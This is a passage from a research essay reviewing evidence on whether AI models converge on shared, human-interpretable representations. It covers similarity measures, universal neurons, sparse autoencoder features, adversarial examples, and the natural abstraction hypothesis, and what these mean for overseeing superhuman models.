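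Bangachev and colleagues suggest why two models might agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on the distances between them. They treat a representation as a sum of a few attributes, each with its own direction and strength, plus noise. Two models might both represent a wolf as an animal that is furry and wild, and a dog as an animal that is furry and tame. If one model gives "furry" more weight, the distances will differ. But dogs and wolves still share more attributes with each other than with a tractor, so they remain neighbours in both models. They prove that when noise and overlap between attributes are small enough, the number of shared attributes nearly determines which inputs are close together.

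### Untrained models can be more alike than trained ones

Models can have similar representations without having learned anything. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, gave 14 language models 800 questions on mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. The average CKA was 0.612 between trained models and 0.864 between untrained versions with random weights.

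Gröger and colleagues found that measures such as CKA are inflated, and these scores are not calibrated. The inflation may not cancel out when trained and untrained models are compared, even though the models have the same widths. Shi and colleagues show that the chance level of CKA depends on how many directions the activations spread across, which training may change.

However, the neighbour score was also higher for untrained models (0.592) than for trained ones (0.435), while chance would give less than 0.01. Usama and Chang attribute much of the similarity to the design that these language models share. Even with random weights, such networks may group questions by superficial properties like length or wording. High similarity between two language models is therefore poor evidence that they have learned the same concepts, unless researchers also compare them with untrained versions.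 The study does not test whether untrained vision and language models resemble each other, so it does not weaken the evidence for convergence between those two types of model.

Usama and Chang also found that similarity depended on the stage of processing. They divided each trained model at the first layer where a probe could predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. Average CKA was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. The models appeared to process the questions similarly at first and then compute their answers in different ways.

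A probe trained on one model to predict whether its answer was right achieved 66% accuracy, on average, when applied to another model. Always guessing the more common outcome would have achieved 62.9%. An overseer would want models to share the concept "this answer is correct", but this result is only slight evidence that they represent it in the same way.

### What remains of premise 1

Premise 1 holds best for models trained on the same kind of data. When Koepke and colleagues gave six language models captions for images from a single category, the models' lists of distances had rank correlations of 0.94–0.98, even across model families. This fine-grained agreement matters for oversight because people will probably supervise many superhuman models through language. But these models share much of their training text and basic design, so their agreement could have causes other than the structure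 of the world.

Comparisons between vision and language models support a weaker version of the premise. Their representations share broad groupings far more than expected by chance, and this agreement increased with language ability among the models that Huh and colleagues tested. Whether it is still increasing depends on how researchers measure ability, and the evidence on global structure depends on how they correct the similarity scores.

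Convergence may also be weakest for unfamiliar things. Bangachev and colleagues found that models agree more about common English words than about rare ones. The pattern fits an error inversely proportional to the square root of a word's frequency, so a word 100 times rarer would have ten times the error. Huh and colleagues limit their claim to systems that perform well on many tasks. They say a specialised system could rely on shortcuts that have little to do with a general picture of reality, and that robotics has not yet shown the same convergence as vision and language.

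Even a high similarity score would not show that two models share a particular concept. These measures average over every input, so a distinction that matters in only a few cases barely affects the score. Two models could share nearly all their neighbours and still differ on the few programs that a reviewer would wrongly approve.

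## Which features models share, and whether people share them

Similarity scores for whole representations can miss both differences in individual concepts and features that two models share. Networks often store more features than they have units by overlapping the features' directions. Shi and colleagues note that this overlap, called superposition, can keep the CKA similarity score of two networks low even when researchers can recover the same features from both.

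Researchers therefore also compare models one feature at a time. In the 2020 essay *Zoom In*, Chris Olah and colleagues proposed the universality claim, which holds that analogous features and circuits (groups of features connected by a network's weights) form in many different models. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) write in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* that if this claim were largely true, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of circuits and consult it whenever they studied a new model.

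*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) distinguishes a strong and a weak version of the claim that models share features. In the strong version, all models necessarily converge on certain basic elements, while in the weak version they form similar features when they have similar tasks, data and designs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, finds support for the weak version in features and circuits that recur across models. The argument from convergence depends on something closer to the strong version, because developers may train superhuman models on tasks and data that differ from today's.

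### Neurons that recur in GPT-2

Gurnee and colleagues looked for shared neurons, or single units, where they were most likely to find them. They compared five GPT-2 models that had the same design and training data and differed only in the random seed, which sets a network's starting weights. For each neuron in one model, they calculated how closely its activity over 100 million tokens of text correlated with that of every neuron in each of the other four models, and kept the best match. Some match will always look fairly good by chance, so they subtracted a baseline:

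excess correlation = average over the other models of (best match among neurons − best match among random mixtures of neurons)

A neuron with an average best match of 0.8 and a baseline of 0.2 has an excess correlation of 0.6. Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5, though they say no threshold is principled. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 medium (about 1.3%) met this threshold, compared with 4.16% in GPT-2 small.

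The universal neurons usually had clear meanings. Many responded to a single word or part of a word, and 18 of the 26 letters had their own neuron. Others responded to plurals, medical writing, places in Canada or a comma just before the current word. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), a follow-up study, found that such neurons appear early in training, that over 80% stay universal at later stages, and that removing them makes the models' predictions significantly worse.

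Some shared neurons perform a function instead of responding to a topic. One changes how evenly the model spreads probability across possible next words, while hardly affecting which words it ranks highest. Others switch off an attention head, a component that brings in information from earlier in the text. Researchers can describe these functions, but an ordinary labeller would need training to sort sentences by them. So even a small model from 2019 has features that recur across training runs but that most people would not recognise.

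The 1–4% figure probably understates how much these models share, because a feature can also be a direction across many neurons. Two networks could have the same set of directions, but oriented differently relative to their neurons. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reports this pattern in small language models, where features from two training runs match only after researchers rotate one network's activation space to fit the other's.

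### Matching features from sparse autoencoders

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for features spread over many neurons. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) used them to compare pairs of models from the Pythia, Gemma and Llama families. They ran the same text through both models and paired each feature in one with the feature in the other whose activity correlated with it most. They then discarded the feature pairs that seemed unsuitable, typically leaving about 20%.

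Next they asked whether the paired features were arranged in similar ways. Their main measure runs from 0 to 1 and shows how well linear transformations can line up two sets of directions. For middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, it was 0.70, compared with 0.009 when they paired features at random. A measure based on the distances between features was only 0.195, which fits the earlier finding that distances match less well across models than relations do.

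Some groups of related features matched better than others. Between two small Pythia models, 24 pairs of emotion features scored 0.83, and shuffling the pairs reduced this to 0.15. Country features also matched well in Pythia, but between two Gemma models their score was not clearly better than chance (p = 0.07).

The unmatched 80% could mean that the models have different features, or that the autoencoders describe the same features differently. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested the second possibility by keeping the language model fixed. They trained two autoencoders, differing only in random seed, on the same layer of Pythia-160M with the same data in the same order. They then used an algorithm to find the best one-to-one matching between the two dictionaries, each with 32,768 features.

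Each feature in an autoencoder has two directions, one that determines what activates it and one that it adds to the reconstruction. Paulo and Belrose counted a feature as shared if both directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the corresponding directions of a single feature in another autoencoder. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.) Only 42% of the features met this threshold, and the figure was 30% for a dictionary of 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B. When they trained nine autoencoders on Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the others.

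Overlap was higher with smaller dictionaries, longer training and an older type of autoencoder. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder divides up a model's activations in a useful way but doesn't give a complete list of the features the model uses. This makes Lan and colleagues' 20% hard to interpret. If two autoencoders trained on the same model can share fewer than half their features, a missing match between two models is weak evidence that the models differ.

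Autoencoders trained from different seeds may differ mostly in where they draw the boundaries between features. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 finding by Gerasimov and colleagues that features which rarely match across seeds concentrate in a limited set of directions, and that this set recurs. The autoencoders would then find the same region of activation space but divide it up differently. The boundaries still matter for oversight because a label describes one particular feature.

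### One dictionary for several models

In 2026, several groups avoided the matching problem by training one dictionary for several models at once. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) did this for four language models of about a billion parameters each (Qwen3, Llama-3.2, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3). Each model kept its own connections into and out of the dictionary. During training, the models jointly determined which features were used for a passage, and each model's feature values had to reconstruct the other three models' activations as well as its own. The shared dictionary explained 96.6% as much variance as separate autoencoders, and its features were 1.8 times as strongly correlated across models as those of separate autoencoders matched after training.

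Training of this kind pushes features to be shared, so some of the agreement comes from the training method itself. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) found that the standard form of crosscoders, a related method for comparing models, overestimates shared structure when two models' activations differ substantially. Some of the features it classed as shared pointed in exactly opposite directions in the two models. According to *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), the standard method practically never finds a feature strictly exclusive to one model, so that paper reserves part of the feature dictionary for each model.

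Ognev and colleagues best address this concern by testing the dictionary on models that weren't used to build it. They froze the dictionary and trained only the connections for each new model. For Qwen3.5-2B, which has a substantially different design, the dictionary explained 97% as much variance as the model's own dedicated autoencoder. For Hunyuan-1.8B, from another company, the figure was 101%. A dictionary tailored to the original four models would probably not have worked so well. However, all the models are small and learned from text, so the result supports only weak universality.

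Even with a shared dictionary, models differ in when a feature activates. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) trained a shared dictionary on Llama, Qwen3, SmolLM2 and Falcon3 and examined 590 candidate features. For each feature, it listed the inputs that activated the feature most in each model, then compared the lists between models. The median overlap, measured as the number of inputs on both lists divided by the number on either, was 0.569. If each list had 100 inputs, about 73 would appear on both.

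Models also differ in how they use a shared feature. Ognev and colleagues scored the effect of each labelled feature on a model's output, and the scores correlated at only 0.48 on average between models. A feature can therefore respond to similar text in two models but affect their answers differently. An overseer who had checked a "deception" feature in one model would still need to test its effect in another.

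### How many features get a label that works

Dictionaries contain too many features for people to label by hand, so researchers usually have a language model do it. The model reads passages that strongly activate a feature and writes a description. Researchers then test whether the description can be used to predict which new passages will activate the feature.

Paulo and Belrose tested each description on 100 passages that activated the feature and 100 that did not. The average score was 0.72, where guessing would give about 0.5 and perfect predictions 1. A quarter of the features scored below 0.62, and only a quarter above 0.8.

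Features that appeared in more of the autoencoders had higher-scoring descriptions on average, but many unshared features also had good labels. For example, one autoencoder had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865, but the nearest match in the other autoencoder responded to small groups of characters inside longer words.

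Ognev and colleagues used a stricter test, which required a clarity score of at least 0.9. Clarity is roughly whether text written to fit a description activates the feature. When they gave each shared feature one description and tested it on all four models, only 10.6% of the combinations of description and model passed. The figure for separate autoencoders was between 4.1% and 10.2%, so sharing a dictionary did not make features harder to label.

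The descriptions that passed were also incomplete. Their average score for purity, which is roughly whether a feature responds to the described property and little else, was only 0.46. A feature with low purity would also respond to things the description did not mention, and a monitor that relied on the label would misread those cases.

Labelling may fail because of the feature, the dictionary or the model that writes the labels, so these percentages do not measure how much of a network people could ever understand. They may also overstate how well the labels work for people. As the "lack" example showed, two language models can give a word a meaning that people do not give it, so a label that works for a model still needs testing on people.

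### Translating between models without a dictionary

*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the overall arrangement of one model's representations is enough to translate them into another's. It studies embedding models, which turn a passage of text into a single vector for uses such as search. Two embedding models usually give the same passage unrelated vectors. The paper's method, vec2vec, learns to translate between them without matched pairs of vectors for the same passage. It learns from a million vectors from each model, computed from different passages.

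The translator passes each vector through a space common to both models, and training imposes three main requirements. Another network should be unable to tell translated vectors from genuine ones. A vector translated into the other model's space and back should return to where it started. Vectors that were similar before translation should remain similar afterwards.

To test the result, Jha and colleagues translated vectors from one model and, for each one, looked for the closest of 8,192 genuine vectors in the other model. The closest vector came from the same passage 82–100% of the time, depending on the pair of models. Three of the models, GTE, E5 and Stella, were built on the same earlier network, BERT, and their vectors matched 99–100% of the time even without translation. Granite and GTR have different origins, and their vectors almost never matched without translation, but 99% matched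 after translation with vec2vec.

The method worked much less well on hospital records, which differ from the search queries and encyclopaedia text used for training. Accuracy was 60% when translating from Granite to GTR and 1% from GTR to E5. The low accuracy may reflect a failure of the translator rather than a difference in how the models represent medical text. Training was unstable, and Jha and colleagues kept the best of several attempts.

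For ordinary text, vec2vec is stronger evidence of a common structure than a few shared neighbours, because it can identify individual passages. But it could translate a distinction equally well whether everyone understood it or no one did. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) accordingly treats human understanding and universality as separate questions.

Unpaired translation also works between people. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) translated brain responses to images from one person to another and found the right image 82% of the time. This shows that different people's brain responses to images have something in common, but the paper did not translate between people and models, which is what premise 2 is about.

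### Researchers notice the features they recognise

The evidence for universality may overrepresent features that people can name. Researchers will notice an edge detector or a dog detector because they already have a name for it, and will look for it again in the next network. Olah and colleagues called their own evidence anecdotal. They also described a neuron that responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. A researcher would be less likely to spot a similarly odd combination in another network, or to count it as the same feature.

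The methods can also introduce this selection. Lan and colleagues discarded pairs of features that responded most to punctuation, spaces or line breaks, and kept only pairs that shared at least one of their five most activating words. They had reason to think the discarded pairs were bad matches, but the filter also removed any shared feature not tied to recognisable words. Removing the "non-concept" pairs raised the similarity scores significantly.

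Gurnee and colleagues chose universal neurons by correlation alone, regardless of whether people could recognise what the neurons represented. They then sorted the neurons into families with several hundred automatic tests, based mainly on vocabulary and grammar. These tests can only find properties that someone thought to test for. Ognev and colleagues searched for 13 families of concepts that earlier interpretability papers had reported, and rejected most of the candidates they found.

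A fair test of premise 2 has to measure how widely a feature recurs across models before anyone interprets it, and let people answer that the feature means nothing to them.

### Shared dimensions in human and animal vision

Two earlier studies had linked agreement among models to agreement with the brain. Chen and Bonner's *Universal dimensions of visual representation* (2025) compared many vision networks with brain scans of people looking at natural images. The dimensions that recurred across networks matched the brain best. When the researchers reduced each network to fewer than ten of its most universal dimensions, its similarity to the brain hardly changed.

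Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Universality of representation in biological and artificial neural networks*, selected sentences and images on which models agreed strongly or weakly. They found that the models matched brain responses better on those with strong agreement. Neither study tested whether people could say what the shared dimensions meant.

In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) gave 162 vision models 22,248 photographs of everyday objects, 12 for each of 1,854 categories. For each model, they calculated how similar every pair of photographs was and broke the resulting table into 50 dimensions. Each dimension assigns every photograph a number that is zero or higher. For example, one dimension might have high values for food and low values for everything else.

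They then matched each dimension one-to-one with the dimensions of every other model. A dimension's universality score was its average agreement with its matches, measured by squared cosine similarity and corrected for chance. Scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Repeated analyses of a single model had a median agreement of 0.84, so even the most universal dimensions were far from identical across models.

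People looked at the 64 photographs with the highest values on each of 1,059 representative dimensions and judged whether the photographs shared a meaning, an appearance, both or neither. Most raters chose "neither" for 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4% of the most universal ones. For 80% of the most universal dimensions, the raters saw a shared meaning, with or without a shared appearance.

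Universal dimensions also better predicted which of three photographs people chose as the odd one out. The more universal half of each model's dimensions predicted 42% of choices, compared with 37% for the other half and 33% for guessing. The difference is small but consistent across models. The universal half also better predicted the activity of neurons in the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, a brain area involved in recognising objects.

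These results are good evidence for premise 2, at least for everyday objects. If many vision models share a major dimension for such objects, people can very probably tell what it represents. However, the researchers chose photographs of things that already had names, with the same number in each category, which may favour dimensions that follow human categories. Mahner and colleagues found that the links with brains and behaviour remained after they controlled for how closely each model followed those categories. They also acknowledge that most of their models were built for tasks that people find useful.

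Premise 2 also covers only what models share. The model-specific dimensions contributed about as much to each model's similarity structure as the universal ones did. A model could therefore share its most recognisable dimensions with people and still depend heavily on others that people cannot interpret.

The method could also miss a property that has a large effect on what a model does. If the property varies little across ordinary photographs, it has little effect on the distances between them, so it is unlikely to appear among the model's 50 dimensions.

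### Features that models share and people cannot see

When a small, often invisible change to a photograph fools one image classifier, the altered photograph (an adversarial example) often fools others too, even if they have different designs. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued that this happens because the change adds a real pattern that several models have learned to use and that people do not notice.

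They defined the idea for a simple case with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. A feature f assigns a number to each image x. It is useful if its sign tends to match the label, and robust if this remains true after the worst small change δ that an attacker is allowed to make:

useful: average of y · f(x) > 0

robust: average of the lowest possible y · f(x + δ) > 0

Suppose y · f(x) averages 0.3 on ordinary photographs, but an attacker can always lower it by 0.5. The average then falls to −0.2 under attack, so the feature is useful on ordinary photographs but not robust.

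To show that networks learn such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set whose labels looked wrong to people. They took photographs from CIFAR-10, a ten-class collection, and randomly chose a new class for each one. They then altered each photograph slightly until a trained network assigned it to the new class, which became its label. A picture labeled "cat" might still look exactly like a dog.

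They trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels. It was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. In a harder version, they gave every picture in a class the same wrong label, so the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer. The new network still got 43.7% right. It must have learned from the invisible changes, and the features it learned must also occur in ordinary photographs.

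Ilyas and colleagues then compared several network designs. The designs that learned most from such a training set were also fooled most often by the original network's adversarial examples, as one would expect if the networks shared the invisible features. These features are a clear counterexample to premise 2, because the models share them and use them to make correct predictions, but people could not use them to label a single photograph.

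Ang Li and colleagues dispute how much this shows in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023). They tested the same kind of features in models that learn without labels, such as those that fill in hidden parts of an image. Features that were useful in labelled training were of little use in these models, while robust features carried over better. Li and colleagues therefore regard the invisible features as shortcuts specific to one way of training.

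If they are right, the invisible features are not part of a universal picture of the world, and a believer in strong universality can ignore them. They are harder for an overseer to ignore, because the leading developers train their models in broadly similar ways, and a shortcut specific to one way of training could appear in all the models an overseer has to compare.

Another reply is that better training can make a network's features more human. In *Ensemble Everything Everywhere* (2024), Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan gave a classifier several versions of each image at different resolutions and combined the results. A change meant to fool the classifier had to work at every resolution, and the changes that succeeded often made sense to people. One attack turned a cloud into a mountain by adding a dark outline and leaving the white of the cloud as snow. Another turned an elephant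 into a dinosaur by making it green and adding spikes.

Later that year, Jie Zhang and colleagues found that the design had mainly made successful attacks harder to find. They used stronger attacks to remove most of the robustness that Fort and Lakshminarayanan had reported. The classifier was therefore still sensitive to small changes, even if the first attacks to succeed looked meaningful. The experiment still suggests that whether a network's features look human depends partly on how developers build it, which counts against the idea that convergence produces human features automatically.

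### Inputs that only one model finds familiar

Model metamers are inputs that produce nearly the same activations in a model but look or sound different to people. They are the reverse of adversarial examples, which look almost the same to people but produce different outputs from a model. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023), Jenelle Feather and colleagues made metamers for networks that recognise images or speech. They recorded a network's activations for a natural image or sound, then adjusted noise until it produced matching activations at a chosen layer.

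If a network ignored the same differences as people do, its metamers of a dog should still look like a dog to people. But people often could not recognise metamers made from late layers at all, even though the network matched them to "dog". Changing the models made the metamers easier to recognise but did not remove the problem.

These results are evidence that individual networks represent the world differently from people. But Feather and colleagues also showed each network's metamers to other networks, and the metamers that people failed to recognise were generally unrecognisable to other networks too. Much of what made a network unlike people also made it unlike other networks, as premise 2 would lead us to expect.

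An overseer could use this by running several separately trained models on the same input. If one model detects something the others don't, its label for that feature deserves less trust. The check would catch many metamers, but it would miss the features Ilyas and colleagues found, because the models would agree on those.

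## Natural abstractions and the theoretical case for shared concepts

Experiments on today's models cannot show whether superhuman models will share concepts with people. A good theory might, and the most developed one is the natural abstraction hypothesis. John Wentworth set it out in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021) as three claims:

1. Abstractability: for most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system captures everything about it that matters far away.
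2. Convergence: many kinds of learner find and use roughly the same summaries.
3. Human-compatibility: these summaries are the concepts that people use in everyday thought and language.

A gear, for example, contains an enormous number of vibrating atoms, but its rotation angle is enough to predict what the rest of the gearbox will do. Wentworth thinks chaos explains much of why so little information is enough. When balls bounce around a box, tiny uncertainties about their positions grow with each collision, until nobody can predict where any ball will be. The number of balls, their total energy and the volume of the box stay the same, so predictions about the box's distant future have to rely on those.

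The hypothesis applies to learners with limited computing power, since a learner that could simulate every atom would not need summaries. If all three claims hold, they support the first three premises of the argument from convergence. Models would converge with one another and with people because of the structure of the world.

### Mediation and redundancy

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) formalizes the idea. A latent is a variable that a learner uses to explain its observations but does not observe directly. Suppose somebody flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000. If the first batch contains 700 heads, the second will probably contain about 700 too. The bias is a latent that explains why the batches resemble each other.

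Call the two batches X₁ and X₂. A latent Λ is a **natural latent** if it meets two conditions:

mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

redundancy: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

Mediation means that once you know Λ, one part of the system gives no further information about the other. If you know that the coin lands heads 70% of the time, seeing the first batch won't change your forecast for the second. Redundancy means that either part alone is enough to work out Λ. The bias meets this condition approximately, because 1,000 flips usually reveal it to within about three percentage points. The bias is therefore close to a natural latent for two large batches, but not for two single flips, because one flip reveals very little about it.

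Many variables meet only one condition. The full record of the first batch mediates, but nobody could reconstruct it from the second. Whether a coin lands mostly heads is usually clear from either batch, but it doesn't mediate. Coins that land heads 55% and 95% of the time both count as "mostly heads", so the first batch would still improve a forecast of the second.

Wentworth and Lorell's standard physical example is temperature. In a gas at equilibrium, you can find the temperature of the whole by measuring any sizeable portion. Once you know the temperature, knowing the exact motions of the molecules in one portion gives you almost no more information about those in a distant portion.

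### The translation theorem

The theorem is about two agents, Alice and Bob, who may describe the world in completely different terms. It assumes that they agree on how to divide their observations into X₁ and X₂, that they make the same predictions about both, and that each has a latent that mediates between X₁ and X₂. Alice can then be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

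In the coin example, Alice might describe the coin by its probability of heads. Bob might instead describe the position of its centre of mass and the shape of its edge. If his description explains everything the two batches have in common, it must contain enough information to calculate the probability Alice uses.

This is because X₁ and X₂ are independent once the value of Bob's latent is fixed, so the value of Alice's latent calculated from X₁ is independent of the value calculated from X₂. But by redundancy, these two values are always equal. Independent quantities that are always equal must be constant. Each value of Bob's latent therefore allows only one value of Alice's, so his latent determines hers.

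For the guarantee to hold, Alice's latent must also be redundant, meaning that she can calculate it from either batch alone. Bob could use the first batch itself as his latent, since anyone who knows the first batch learns nothing more about the second by looking at the first again. Alice's latent would then have to be a function of the first batch. Bob could also use the second batch, so her latent must be a function of that batch too.

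In practice the conditions hold only approximately, so Wentworth and Lorell also bound the error. They measure it in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin flip. If mediation is off by ε_med and redundancy by ε_red, Bob's latent leaves at most this much uncertainty about Alice's:

ε_med + 2ε_red

They calculate the bound for a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Alice's variable is the median of the first batch, which is just whether most of the flips were heads. Bob's latent is the bias, which mediates exactly, so ε_med is 0. The second batch usually has the same majority as the first, and seeing it leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty on average about the first batch's majority. The bound is therefore about 0.12 bits, so someone who knows only the bias can nearly always say which side came up more often. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes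 from the roughly 6% of coins whose bias is within about 0.03 of one half.

Alice's variable in this calculation is redundant but does not mediate, and Bob's latent still determines it. So a human concept can be found in a model's latents if the concept is redundant and the model's latents mediate.

### When no natural latent exists

Two things can be closely related without having a natural latent. Suppose two thermometers on a hillside show whole degrees. The lower one always shows either the same temperature as the upper one or one degree more, with equal probability. A redundant latent would have to label each possible reading so that the two thermometers' readings always had the same label.

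When the upper thermometer reads 10, the lower one may read 10 or 11, so those readings need the same label. The lower one can also read 11 when the upper one reads 11, and it could then have read 12 instead, so 12 needs that label too. Repeating this step up and down the scale gives every temperature the same label. A label that is the same at every temperature can't explain why the readings rise and fall together, so it doesn't mediate between them, and no exact natural latent exists.

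A gap in the temperatures would break the chain. If the hillside were always either below 5 degrees or above 25, both readings would always fall in the same group, "cold" or "warm". That label would be a natural latent if the readings were independent within each group.

Without a gap, people can still divide the scale for convenience. If they call everything above 20 degrees "warm", the thermometers will nearly always agree on the label, but it leaves most of the relationship between their readings unexplained. Another learner might draw the line at 15, and nothing in the readings would make either choice better. *Convergence of abstractions* gives examples where people disagree, such as whether a colour is blue or green and how "freedom" applies to a particular situation. A model that tracks the exact colour could represent everybody's boundary between blue and green, but overseers would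 still have to indicate which one they meant.

### What the theorem leaves open about superhuman models

The theorem guarantees a translation where natural latents exist. The argument from convergence holds only if, in addition, human concepts are natural latents, trained networks store them, and better predictors keep them.

Ordinary objects are the most promising case. In *Alignment By Default* (2020), Wentworth argues that "tree" is a natural abstraction because it captures what one tree reveals about distant trees and omits details such as the pattern of its bark. The concepts that overseers need may fit the theory less well. A back door can take up one line of a million-line program and leave no trace elsewhere. Nobody could detect it from the half of the program without that line, so "this program contains a back door" isn't redundant across the two halves. The general concept of a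 back door might still be a natural abstraction, since many programs have similar back doors, but the theorem would not guarantee that a model's latents reveal whether a particular program has one.

Even when a model's latents determine a human concept, the model may not store that concept separately. *Alignment By Default* points out that a simulation of every molecule in a forest contains all the facts about its trees, but no simple variable for "tree". Real networks often do have a neuron or direction that responds to trees. Wentworth thinks this is because passing on a small summary takes fewer resources than passing on every detail. Wentworth and Lorell similarly expect systems with limited bandwidth to represent natural latents, because no mediator contains less information. Networks trained to predict probably work this way to some extent, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

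The assumption that both agents make the same predictions is also a problem, since a superhuman model will predict some things better than people do. Wentworth and Lorell allow Alice and Bob to disagree about other observations, so the theorem could still cover everyday objects that people already predict well. But in areas where the model predicts better, a human concept might not be redundant. For example, doctors might believe that either of two tests reveals a certain disease. A model with more data might find that the tests detect two different diseases that usually occur together. The doctors' concept would then be mistaken, and the theorem would give no reason to expect the model to use it.

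The guarantee also holds in only one direction. If a human concept is natural, the model's latents determine it, but people's concepts need not determine the model's. A superhuman model could therefore hold every human concept and many more. Wentworth expects that people could learn an AI's unfamiliar concepts, at least until AI hardware is large enough to handle abstractions that won't fit in a human brain.

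### Objections to the mathematics

Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner published a detailed critique of Wentworth's theory in 2023. They were responding to earlier theorems, but several of their objections also apply to the 2025 one.

One objection is that information theory does not account for how hard a translation is to compute. Some functions scramble a number in a way that is easy to do but practically impossible to undo, even though the scrambled number determines the original exactly. Under the theorem, a model could hold a scrambled version of a human concept, and the translation would exist even though nobody could carry it out. Wentworth agreed that the theory needed to deal with this. Training probably favours representations that a network's later layers can use, but researchers might still struggle to read them with a probe.

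They also object that redundancy depends on how one divides up the world. Imagine two magnets that are always on the same side of a table. The position of either magnet reveals which side they are on, so that fact is redundant. But somebody could also describe the magnets by their midpoint and the distance between them. Only the midpoint reveals the side, so the same fact is no longer redundant. Wentworth replied that physical causes act locally, which gives learners a strong reason to divide the world into local regions. Jenner was unconvinced because physicists often find it useful to describe particles by their centre of mass. The 2025 theorem avoids the problem by assuming that Alice and Bob already agree on the division, but a superhuman model and its overseers might not.

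The earlier theorems also described what happens at infinite distance, where few human concepts would remain relevant. For example, a gear's rotation matters to someone standing next to the machine but not to anyone in another galaxy. Wentworth accepted this criticism too. The 2025 error bounds partly address it by covering parts of the world that are a finite distance apart, but a concept can still be natural at one distance and irrelevant at another.

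Their most practical complaint was that nobody had run a major experiment. Wentworth's 2021 plan was to simulate realistic systems in detail, calculate which information survives at a distance, and check whether people recognise it. He hoped to end up with a tool that could find the natural abstractions in any environment. Two years later, he had run only fairly simple checks, on networks that recognise handwritten digits. *Natural abstractions*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, estimates that only the equivalent of one to ten people work on the subject full-time.

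### Whether convergence depends on the learner

In *Abstractions are not Natural* (2024), Harwood argues that learners share concepts almost entirely because they are alike. He says they converge only if they have similar sensors, surroundings, goals and limits on memory and computation. For example, a system with a black-and-white camera won't form the concept "blue", however long it studies the same scene as a system with a colour camera.

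Harwood illustrates the role of goals with a game on a grid of 36 pixels. A program moves a cursor around the grid and can turn each pixel black or white. In one version, it scores points for black pixels in the top half and white pixels in the bottom half. With enough memory, the program could list the right action for every pixel, but a program that had to be short would use the categories "top half" and "bottom half". If the game rewarded white pixels around the edge and black ones in the middle, a short program would use "edge" and "middle".

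The grid starts in a random pattern, so knowing one pixel doesn't help predict another, and there is no shared information for a natural latent to summarise. The game is therefore consistent with the theorem, but it shows that a learner's goals can give it useful concepts that the world alone would not. Many concepts that overseers care about, such as "harmful" or "what the user wanted", may depend on human goals in the same way.

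Wentworth agreed with Harwood that learners need mostly the same surroundings to converge, but rejected the other conditions. People can't see ultraviolet light or radio waves, yet both became useful concepts as human capabilities grew. Wentworth said it would count against his hypothesis if learners with fairly general capabilities but different goals and constraints failed to converge. He expects narrower systems to use only some of the natural abstractions, but from the same discrete set. A capable system could do without natural abstractions, but might need exponentially more computation or data.

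This reply makes the hypothesis testable, as long as its defenders say in advance what counts as generally capable. Otherwise they could dismiss any counterexample as too narrow. A broadly superhuman model should count as generally capable by any reasonable standard, so if Wentworth is right, the hypothesis should apply to it better than to today's models.

A commenter suggested putting both of Harwood's programs on the same board. Each would then have to predict the other's moves, and would do better if it learned the other's categories. Similarly, a superhuman model working among people would need many human concepts to predict what people do, even if its own goals were very different. But it might learn those concepts only as facts about people, and use other concepts to write code or plan research.

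### The convergent abstraction hypothesis

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, an essay from May 2026, accepts that learners often converge but makes a weaker claim about why. It argues that abstractions converge when learners have similar surroundings and face similar selection pressures, as happened with the bodies of sharks and dolphins. Their ancestors were very different, but both had to swim fast without wasting energy. Their shape also depended on having a spine. Squid and octopuses, which are aquatic predators without one, look nothing like sharks. Convergence among learners may likewise be real and useful but disappear when the design or training changes.

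Some of these pressures affect every learner. Computation always takes time and energy, so any learner benefits from compressing what it knows. Describing an apple atom by atom would take about 10²⁵ quantities, but a handful, such as its position and momentum, are often enough. The essay therefore predicts that even aliens would have arithmetic, geometry and the concept of an object. Aliens that lived at roughly our scale would probably also have concepts such as "liquid", "container" and "tool". Aliens would be likely to have the concepts "apple", "money" and "promise" only if they studied Earth or learned from human data. Today's models do learn from human data, so both hypotheses predict that they will agree about apples and money.

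The essay's main evidence that convergence can depend on design is Fort and Lakshminarayanan's multi-resolution image classifier, which seemed to have more human-like features than ordinary classifiers. The essay concludes that networks trained on internet images learn human-like visual concepts only if their design includes such a constraint. Stronger attacks later undermined that result, so the evidence is weaker than the essay suggests. Ordinary classifiers better support its wider point, because they agree with people on natural photographs but not on adversarial examples.

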